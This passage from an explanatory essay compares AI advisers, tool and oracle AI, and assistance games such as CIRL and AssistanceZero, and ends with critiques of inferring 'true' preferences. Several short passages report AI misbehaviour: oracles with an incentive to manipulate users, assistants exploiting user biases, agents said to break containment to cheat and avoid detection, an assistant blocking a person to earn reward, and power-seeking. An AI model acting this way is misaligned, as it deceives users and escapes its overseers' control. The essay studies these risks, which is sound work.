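AIAD's final estimates of the traveller's goals were slightly better than those of the automated methods. De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain its lead, and attribute more of the lead to travellers ignoring bad advice. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it directly, for example by simulating travellers who accept all advice and measuring how much of the lead remained. Their results are also averages, so they provide little information about rare but very bad outcomes.

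De Peuter and Kaski measured how often travellers accepted advice. The acceptance rate rose over the first five interactions while the error in the estimated reward fell, which suggests that a better estimate led to better advice. After ten interactions the acceptance rate dropped sharply, although the estimate was no worse. To find out why, they checked how often the same travellers would have accepted a random suggestion. That rate also fell, because the plan was filling up and few changes would have improved it. So a refusal can mean that the advice was bad, that the traveller was biased, or that the plan was nearly finished.

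All of this involves simulated people who are designed to refuse bad advice. How reliably they refuse it depends on β₂, the parameter for comparing the advice with their own idea. In the day trip, β₂ ranged from 10 to 40. The table shows what happens when advice looks 0.2 worse than the traveller's own idea, a loss equal to almost two and a half hours at sights that suit her perfectly.

| β₂ | Switches to one such suggestion | Switches to at least one of ten |
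|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 17% |
| 10 | 12% | 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 99% |

The last row, which lies outside De Peuter and Kaski's range, describes someone who is no better at judging advice than their typical traveller is at thinking up ideas. Such a person would still catch some bad suggestions when finally comparing them with leaving the plan alone, but the protection is much weaker than in the simulations. It weakens further if the assistant keeps making bad suggestions.

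Weak refusals also undermine the argument about caution. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the traveller likes boats, and the assistant suggests the boat tour because it expects her to refuse if she doesn't. If her β₂ is really 2, she accepts 35 percent of the time when she dislikes boats, and the suggestion leaves her worse off by about 0.08 on average. A cautious automated planner would have left the tour out and avoided this loss. An adviser that overestimates how reliably people refuse bad suggestions can therefore do more harm than an assistant that acts alone and accounts for the fact that nobody will stop it.

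Some biases, such as optimism, can make refusal even less reliable. The anchoring bias in the day trip does not, because it only makes travellers refuse more. The optimistic baker expects to sell 45 croissants when sales average 40. If a missed sale costs as much as an unsold croissant, 42 and 48 look equally good to the baker, because each is three away from 45, but 48 is actually much worse. If an assistant wrongly advises 48, the baker's judgement offers little protection, because both are making the same mistake.

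De Peuter and Kaski accept that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, but reply that the assistant can allow for these biases if its user model includes them. This would help, but it makes the person's safety depend on the user model again, when people's ability to refuse advice was meant to protect them if the assistant's model was wrong. Their experiments covered errors in the assistant's model of the reward function but not in the user model, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human.

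The simulations did not test the claim that an adviser must be understandable, because the assistant never gave reasons for its advice. De Peuter and Kaski suggest that future assistants could add information, such as visualisations, to convince people that a recommendation is good. But an explanation can convince people without helping them understand, and an older debate about advisory AI depended partly on this difference.

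### Tools and oracles

Two publications in 2012 considered whether a very capable AI system would be safer if it only gave answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an *Oracle AI*, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In the other, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called a *tool*.

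In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised a charity that wanted to give a superhuman AI system a goal in harmony with human wishes and let it act. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He proposed an alternative modelled on Google Maps, which he called a tool rather than an agent. An agent calculates which action would score highest on some measure and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky argued that programmers could turn most agents into tools by replacing the instructions for "execution" with instructions for "communication".

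He also thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. Google Maps may misunderstand a question and recommend a bad route, but it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere. In his view, this set tools apart from oracles, which people usually imagined as systems with their own goals, locked in a box.

By this definition, AIAD is not a tool. Google Maps scores routes, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's planner scores *suggestions* by what it predicts the traveller will do when she hears them. A tool would put the distant garden at the top of a list. The AIAD assistant may suggest a café halfway there, because it has calculated that she will then be willing to consider the garden. It does this to serve the objective it has inferred for her, but it still chooses what to say for its effect on her, so Karnofsky's reason for trusting a tool doesn't apply. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge in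 their ethical statement that an assistant with a very accurate user model might find ways to weaken a person's control, for example by exploiting their biases. Armstrong and O'Rourke had made this point more generally in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where they expected most oracles to have an incentive to manipulate users through their answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "Just make suggestions" is not yet a safe design. He argued that somebody still has to specify what makes a suggestion good, and that the obvious specifications go wrong. If the program's score depends on how accurate the user's beliefs are, it might give a patient a hopeless prognosis that comes true because the patient despairs. If the score depends on the outcome alone, it might tell the patient something false that happens to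 lead to a good result.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the advice. If someone asks a chess computer why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by looking at it whether the protein will fold as predicted. This problem also limits De Peuter and Kaski's claims. Their traveller can preview the new route and see that it involves too much walking, so she has a reason to refuse it. When people can't judge a suggestion, they can accept it on trust, refuse it on principle, or test it first, as doctors test a new drug before they prescribe it.

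### Would people keep using advisers?

Even if advice is safer, people may not settle for it. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will turn to agents because agents are more useful. Most people who ask for directions would rather be driven there. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software cannot make the system more than twice as fast. People also check a program's answers less as they come to trust it, until they approve whatever it proposes.

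Branwen's best example is chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the humans limited themselves to preparing openings.

In chess, though, the computer knows the objective as well as the player does, and De Peuter and Kaski's inventory results suggest that this matters. Advice beat automation by about 20 points when the program had to infer the objective, but when the program knew it, automation scored slightly higher and required no work from the manager. An adviser can therefore compete with an agent for as long as the person knows something about the goal that the software doesn't. This reason for consulting people weakens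 as assistants get better at learning their goals.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that only answers questions. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by taking no action except to communicate. AIAD partly supports this argument, since it learns faster by choosing suggestions for what the response will reveal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) took a different view of where AI was heading, arguing that general intelligence could come from a comprehensive range of AI services, without a single agent pursuing its own goals.

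Karnofsky considered whether people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. But the pressure Branwen describes also affects people who aren't reckless. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator gave an example from his ordinary work. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

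By 2016 Karnofsky had become less confident in tools. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern machine learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

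For a while, neither side's prediction seemed right. A comment on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* called both "fairly wrong", because AI systems had become far more general than Karnofsky's side expected but were still "extremely non-agentic". That has since changed. In September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described recent incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

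Bengio supports a newer form of the advisory proposal, called *Scientist AI*, which developers would explicitly train not to be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the proposal, concedes that even a system that only answers questions influences the world through its answers. If it had goals of its own, it could use its answers to pursue them. Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts, as when a forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another.

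To address the worry that a non-agentic system would lose out to agents, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes separating the part that must stay honest from the part that acts. A predictor with no goals can be part of a larger system that searches databases and runs code under auditable rules, provided these operations serve only to improve the answer to the current question. The paper does not design a full agent along these lines.

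LawZero, Bengio's organisation, now also presents its non-agentic AI as a check on other companies' agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a system that would monitor and assess the models a business already runs, and block them if necessary. This avoids waiting for a person to approve each step, but it lets another AI system decide what to refuse. De Peuter and Kaski left that decision to the traveller because she knows what she wants, whereas a monitoring system would have to be given the user's goals or infer them.

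## Assistance games: acting while uncertain about the goal

Researchers who work on assistance games accept that a traveller can't write down what she wants, but they think an assistant can still make some changes to the plan for her. Much of the planning requires little knowledge of her taste. She needs a train ticket into the city whether she spends the day in museums or in gardens, so an assistant can buy the ticket before it knows which she prefers, leave the afternoon open and watch which sights she adds. On this view, an assistant goes wrong when it acts as if one guess about what she wants were certain. The IRL planner in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments is open to this criticism, because it stopped learning from the traveller once it took over. An assistant that stays uncertain about her objective and keeps learning from her behaviour might save her more effort than an adviser would,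 while avoiding this mistake.

### From hidden goals to a shared game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models such an assistant's problem as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. The person starts each task with a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. On its turn, it can act or do nothing. In one test, people clicked through the folders on a computer to find a file, and the assistant offered shortcuts to the folders they were probably looking for.

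The person follows a fixed policy π, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so the model can describe someone with biases as long as the assistant knows how that person behaves. If the assistant doesn't know, it starts by assuming that people are close to rational and corrects this assumption as it watches them complete more tasks.

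Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, which means that no fast general method is known. But their proof relies on very unusual cases, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until the task is over. They therefore also studied an easier case, in which the person recognises helpful actions, gains one point from each, and can ignore unhelpful ones without penalty. An assistant that looks only one step ahead then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. On average, it misses at most as many points as the entropy of the goal distribution in bits, which is four for 16 equally likely goals.

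This guarantee depends on the same assumption as the argument for advice, that people will ignore bad help and lose nothing by it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player in a game rather than as part of the environment. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan for aligning AI that people were discussing at the time, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train a system to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL like this. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that they want coffee should make coffee for them, not want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes that people are doing the task efficiently, so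 it leaves out teaching, as when someone interrupts making coffee to show the robot where to find the spare coffee. In their game, the robot works for the person's reward and the person can choose to teach, which avoids both flaws.

Stuart Russell, a co-author, generalised the idea into three principles for designing machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell also argued that this uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell accepted a more modest description of assistance games as a way to analyse a system and make its designers notice how hard it is to specify what they want.

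### The rules of the game

An assistance game consists of:

- *states* s, which both players can see;
- *actions* aᴴ for the person and aᴬ for the assistant;
- *transition probabilities* T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), which depend on both players' actions;
- *reward parameters* ω, which only the person can see;
- a *reward function* R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; ω), whose value counts for both players;
- a *prior distribution* over the starting state and ω, known to both;
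- a *discount factor* γ.

The person and the assistant both try to maximise the same expected sum of discounted rewards. That sum is higher if the assistant understands what the person wants, so the assistant doesn't need to be programmed to learn, and the person doesn't need to be told to teach.

Suppose that the person's policy π is fixed and that the assistant knows it. Shah, Freire and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), showed that the assistant then faces a POMDP in which ω is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are the observations. If the assistant does aᴬ, the state changes with probability

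P(s′ | s, aᴬ; ω) = Σ π(aᴴ | s; ω) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

where the sum runs over everything the person might do. When the assistant sees what she actually does, it updates its beliefs about ω by Bayes' rule.

In AIAD's version of this formula, the assistant's choice appears only inside π. Here it appears inside T, so the assistant can change the state no matter what the person does.

The problem is more complicated when the person can adapt to the assistant. In general, two partners with private information have to reason about everything the other may have seen, which makes such problems extremely hard. In an assistance game, only ω is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a POMDP also, by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the person learns ω. The coordinator might tell the person, "If you turn out to want museums, start with this one;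 if you want gardens, start with that one." The assistant then only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about ω. Solving this POMDP gives the best result the two could achieve together. Real people receive no such instructions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a person and an assistant would arrive at matching strategies by themselves.

### Learning and acting with one policy

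Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with *reward learning*, in which a system first estimates the reward function and then acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so it can take into account how each action affects what it will learn and when.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person wants, while the person is busy. The robot can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling later. Suppose there are three equally likely fillings, the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it uses up some of the person's patience. Making the crust and then asking is worth 0.9, compared with an average of 0.33 for picking a filling at random.

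The robot can also put off questions that may never matter. For example, it needs to know whether wormy apples go in the compost or the bin only if it finds a worm. If that happens with one pie in twenty, waiting to ask lowers the average reward lost to this question from 0.1 to 0.005 per pie. A system that has to finish learning before it acts must either ask about every such possibility or guess.

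These are good arguments against learning first and acting later, but they don't count against AIAD, which also learns while it helps.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) isolates the value of waiting in a *delayed specification assistance game*, where the assistant cannot learn about the objective until a certain time, when it learns it exactly. Until then, it should aim for a state from which it could do well on average across all the objectives the person might have. For the traveller, this could mean booking nothing for the afternoon. Reserving a ticket for every museum in the city would also keep her options open, but it would take tickets from other visitors. Uncertainty about the goal gives an assistant reason to seek more options, and someone still has to make sure that its ways of getting them are harmless.

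### How this differs from AI-advised decision-making

| | AIAD | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Makes suggestions | Acts alongside the person |
| What it has to infer | Objective and biases | Objective |
| What it knows about the person | The kinds of bias the person might have | How a person with each objective behaves |
| What limits the harm from a wrong estimate | The person's refusal | The assistant's uncertainty and the person's own actions |

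The two approaches are more similar than the table suggests. A designer could add biases to the hidden parameters of an assistance game, and the assistant would then infer them together with the objective. De Peuter and Kaski's combined version, AIAD + automation, already does something similar. But work on assistance games has mostly assumed that any biases are known in advance, as part of the person's policy.

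An assistant can do harm if it misjudges how a person makes choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) covers people who are still learning what they like, such as a diner trying different restaurants. In simulations, an assistant with the correct model of how the person learned could help all four types of imperfect learner. An assistant that assumed people already knew their preferences and only made random errors in acting on them could leave them worse off than no assistant.

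De Peuter and Kaski's partial automation represented assistance games poorly because it could observe the person acting only by giving up a step. In most assistance games, the person acts throughout, and the assistant can learn from those actions without giving anything up.

### People who act to be understood

People who know that an assistant is watching may choose their actions based on what it will learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth ω to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − ω.

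Suppose that ω is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The assistant infers that ω is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, but the assistant infers that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore increases the value of the assistant's work by 4.1, while reducing the value of her own by 0.02.

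Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever ω is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A person who ignored the assistant would do this only at exactly 0.5. The usual assumption of IRL, that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, therefore fails for a person who understands how the assistant learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a larger simulation of people steering a robot around a map. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more when the person steered it through several good areas to teach it than when the person steered it straight to the best one and kept it there.

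An assistant can also expect people to be teaching it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show the benefit of this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and an assistant are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the assistant starts out 80 percent sure that the person wants the tall shape, but she wants the wide one and places her block at the side.

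A *literal* assistant assumes that she is just doing the task. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start at the side half the time, so the assistant lowers the probability of the tall shape only to 67 percent. It puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Her only other option, starting on top, would also have failed, because the assistant would then have been certain that she wanted the tall shape.

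A *pragmatic* assistant reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have placed her block on top, to remove all doubt. Since she placed it at the side, the assistant concludes that she wants the wide shape and puts its own block there too. She loses nothing by signalling this way, because she had to place a block at the side anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where people can signal every goal this way without loss, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy, and that a program can find this strategy quickly.

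The proof assumes that people reason perfectly. For people who make errors, the formulas give a weaker result. With β = 1 for the assistant's responses and β = 5 for the person's choices, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 20 to 71 percent. With β = 1 for both, the probability rises only to 31 percent, and the assistant still builds the wrong shape.

A pragmatic assistant can also infer too much from the actions of someone who isn't trying to signal anything. The table shows how often the pair would build the wrong shape if 80 percent of people wanted the tall one and nobody made errors.

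| | Person just does the task | Person tries to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 40% | 0% |

The 40 percent comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where the players share a payoff, a literal assistant with a person who teaches does better than a teaching-aware assistant with a person who doesn't. This favours the literal assistant when nobody knows which kind of person it will meet. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the example, though, people only have this control if they know how the assistant will interpret a block at the side. Neither argument shows how many people would work this out.

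### The limits of efficient learning

Even two perfectly cooperative players may be unable to find their best joint strategy in a reasonable time. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied a game with many rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and then responds. Both receive the same reward.

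A joint strategy specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. With ten preferences, five actions for the person and five responses, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, joint strategies. Choosing one is like agreeing on a small language in which each action stands for one or more preferences. Each additional word helps, but less so the more words they already have. For problems with this property, called *submodularity*, there are efficient methods that find solutions at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one.

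Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used these methods to design learning algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, a statement about the power of randomised computation that most computer scientists think is false.

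The 63 percent is a worst-case guarantee, and an assistant could do much better in ordinary cases. But the result also relies on optimistic assumptions. The person has to follow a particular algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after each round, as if the traveller scored every suggestion honestly. Her preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's past actions. Without this last condition, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn.

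### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The person has to build a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). Both can move around and place or break blocks. Each correct change adds one point to the score, and each incorrect change subtracts one.

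The assistant can do some of the work with little information about the house the person wants. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has marked the outline. Final decorations depend much more on the particular house.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if high rewards follow them. The assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but contributed nothing when it couldn't. A block with probability *p* of being correct earns 2p − 1 points on average, so placing it raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. An untrained assistant can't predict the house, so most of its blocks are wrong, and it learns to stop building before it has learned to predict. The shared reward also includes points for what the person does, which makes it harder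 to tell whether the assistant's own actions helped.

Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, together with some other changes, got it to build 7 percent of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding it this way is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

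Their own method separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of every move, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. The AssistanceZero network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*:

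- the *reward head* gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the *human action head* predicts what the person will do next;
- the *policy head* proposes actions for the assistant;
- the *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.

To choose an action, the program simulates taking it, samples a response from the human action head, scores the result with the reward head, and continues from there. The network then updates its prediction of the house from the simulated response, so the search can account for what the assistant will learn. De Peuter and Kaski's planner does this too, but it uses a list of about a thousand hypothetical travellers, and a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses would be infeasible. AssistanceZero needs no list because it predicts each block separately.

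Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training, with a simulated person who imitated human players. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71 percent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 percent, and the person placed or broke 158 blocks. The assistant built 27 percent of the house. After training, it did just as well using its network alone, without search. A version without memory of earlier moves didn't help at all, as one would expect if the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions.

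### Which model of the person works best

The assistant's training depends on the simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of that person. Two planned to maximise reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann choice rule. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses, and three combined imitation with planning. In each group of three, one version learned from people building alone, one from people building with a human assistant, and one from both. In the table, a lower prediction error means the version better predicted what real people did when they built alone.

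| Model of the person | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, both kinds of recording | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning, both kinds of recording | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people do and predicted their actions poorly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up, so the simulated person fell behind real people. The combination came close to real people in both speed and predicted actions. It also produced the best assistants, while the reward-maximising models produced the worst. AIAD may have the same problem, because De Peuter and Kaski's user model relies on the Boltzmann rule at every step.

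Imitation can reproduce people's systematic mistakes without anyone having to specify them. But it worked here because Laidlaw and colleagues knew which blueprint each person was following, so the model could learn how people with a given goal behave. Nobody has comparable data for travellers, with each person's true objective recorded alongside their behaviour.

### The test with real people

For the final test, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitation, and with an experienced human player who could not see the blueprint. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated how helpful each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 5:

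| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, AssistanceZero had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues modeled its training on the early stages of training a language model. It first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, then to copy the human expert. But the recordings included only nine games with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

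The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while it is uncertain about a complicated goal, but weaker evidence that acting is safe. A misplaced block lowers the score by one point and the person can break it a moment later, whereas many mistakes outside the game are permanent. The participants also knew exactly what they were supposed to build and could see at once when the assistant got it wrong. De Peuter and Kaski's traveller can't say exactly what she wants her day to look like, and her biases may stop her from noticing a mistake.

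### Goals stated in words

The form of a goal is set in advance for AssistanceZero, because every house is an arrangement of blocks on the same grid. But in conversation, people can bring up goals that an assistant's designers never listed. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) extends the framework to a set of goals with no fixed limit, which can grow during the conversation.

Its method, called GOOD, uses a language model to extract possible goals from what the person says and write them as ordinary sentences. The language model then simulates users who have each goal, and the program compares them with the real conversation to estimate how probable that goal is. If the traveller says she would rather not walk much, for example, the list might include "wants a short route" and "wants to sit outdoors". If she then turns down a café terrace, the second goal becomes less probable. This is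 Bayesian updating again, with the language model as the user model.

In tests on grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, GOOD did better than a baseline that didn't explicitly track goals, according to both human and language-model judges. But the users were synthetic, so the results don't show how well a language model can predict what real people with a given goal would say. The program also can't give any weight to a goal until the language model has generated it.

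Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train language models. Each message would count as an action. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. Fooling the person would also raise its score less, because the judge would have the written task. A programming assistant, for example, would have to pass tests that the person never saw, so it would need to fix bugs that the person hadn't noticed.

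In this proposal, the written task stands in for the person's objective and exists before the conversation starts. Some travellers have such a task in mind but haven't stated it yet. Others work out what they want while they talk, but an assistance game treats them as if they had known all along.

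## The objection that there is no single hidden objective to infer

AI-advised decision-making and assistance games give an assistant different powers, but both assume that the traveller has an objective, that random slips and biases distort her choices, and that the assistant only has to find the objective behind them. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers argue instead that people often have no settled objective behind their choices, so an assistant that corrects for "bias" may be imposing its designer's theory of what they want. This objection is deeper than the proof that an observer can't always separate biases from objectives by looking at behaviour, because that proof assumes a true objective exists.

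### Preference purification

Economists faced this problem first. They usually count people as better off when they get more of what they prefer, which works only if preferences are stable. But in experiments, preferences shift with details that seem irrelevant, such as the order of dishes on a cafeteria counter. Many behavioural economists treat these shifts as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach, which it calls *preference purification*. It argues that the approach relies on an imaginary *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

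De Peuter and Kaski's assistant has a similar structure, in which the reward parameters ω describe the inner agent and the bias parameters θ describe the shell. The assistant looks for the plan that is best according to ω.

Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Students in both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

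Suppose a student who already has a mug asks an assistant whether to sell it for $5. The assistant will recommend selling if it treats the fear of loss as a bias, but keeping the mug if it assumes that the choosers underrated a mug they didn't yet own. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the two valuations are inconsistent. But nothing in the experiment shows which one is mistaken, and repeating it with more students would only measure both more precisely.

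Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to question whether a person's true preference can be defined as what they would choose with perfect reasoning, as a defender of purification might propose. Joe takes either the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If they don't, he makes no error by also taking whichever is at the front. Even if a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and there is no reason to think that Joe shares it.

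Purification matters more when someone else acts on the result. Infante and colleagues criticise a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctors would fit a psychological model to the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments, reset the parameters for distortions to their "unbiased" values, and follow the corrected preferences. For example, most people care more about raising the chance of success from 99 percent to certainty than from 10 percent to 11. Under expected utility theory, both increases are worth the same, so the proposal would correct for the difference. But people can make these choices while knowing the probabilities perfectly well, so behaving as if they had misjudged the odds is not evidence that they did.

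Some corrections are still justified under this criticism. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it overpays for exactly the same energy, since the prices provide a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. De Peuter and Kaski's optimistic manager is similar, because sales figures show whether the forecast is too high. The traveller's 500-metre limit is less clear. If she never noticed the distant garden, pointing it out corrects an oversight. If she looks at it on the map and still prefers to stay near her route, it is hard to say why this would be a bias rather than a preference for compact days.

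Later work both defends and challenges purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how their mind arrived at them. This defence doesn't require an inner agent, but coherence alone is not enough to choose between $7.12 and $3.12, since either would be coherent if the student stuck to it. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and sorts methods of inferring what is good for people by which of two principles they use: that what is good for someone doesn't depend on context, or that consumers are sovereign. An assistant can't fully respect both principles when context changes what people choose.

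### Options that no single scale can rank

A person can lack a settled preference between two options without being confused. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) describes a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither better because freedom and security are good in different ways. This is a *preferential gap*, and a person with such gaps has *incomplete preferences*.

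A third option shows why a gap is different from indifference. The person can now:

- *stay* in the democratic country;
- *leave* for the secure one;
- *leave with a raise*, which is the same move with a slightly higher salary.

The person prefers leaving with a raise to leaving without one. If staying and leaving were exactly equal in value, leaving with a raise would therefore be better than staying. But a slightly higher salary doesn't settle a choice between freedom and security, so the person still finds neither staying nor leaving with a raise better.

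No reward function can represent these preferences, because it has to give each option a number. Neither staying nor leaving is better, so they must have the same number. Leaving with a raise is also neither better nor worse than staying, so it must have that number too. Leaving would then be worth the same with or without the raise, which is false.

In an assistance game, the assistant can be uncertain about which reward function a person has, but not about whether they have one. Suppose an assistant considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the person values staying one point more than leaving, or one point less. Both assume a preference, so the assistant will keep looking for one. If the person makes each forced choice by tossing a coin, one option will more often than not be ahead by at least six after 100 choices. With β = 1, a lead that large makes the assistant more than 99 percent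 sure of a preference that doesn't exist. Adding the hypothesis that both options are equally good would help here, but the assistant would then wrongly expect the raise to decide the choice.

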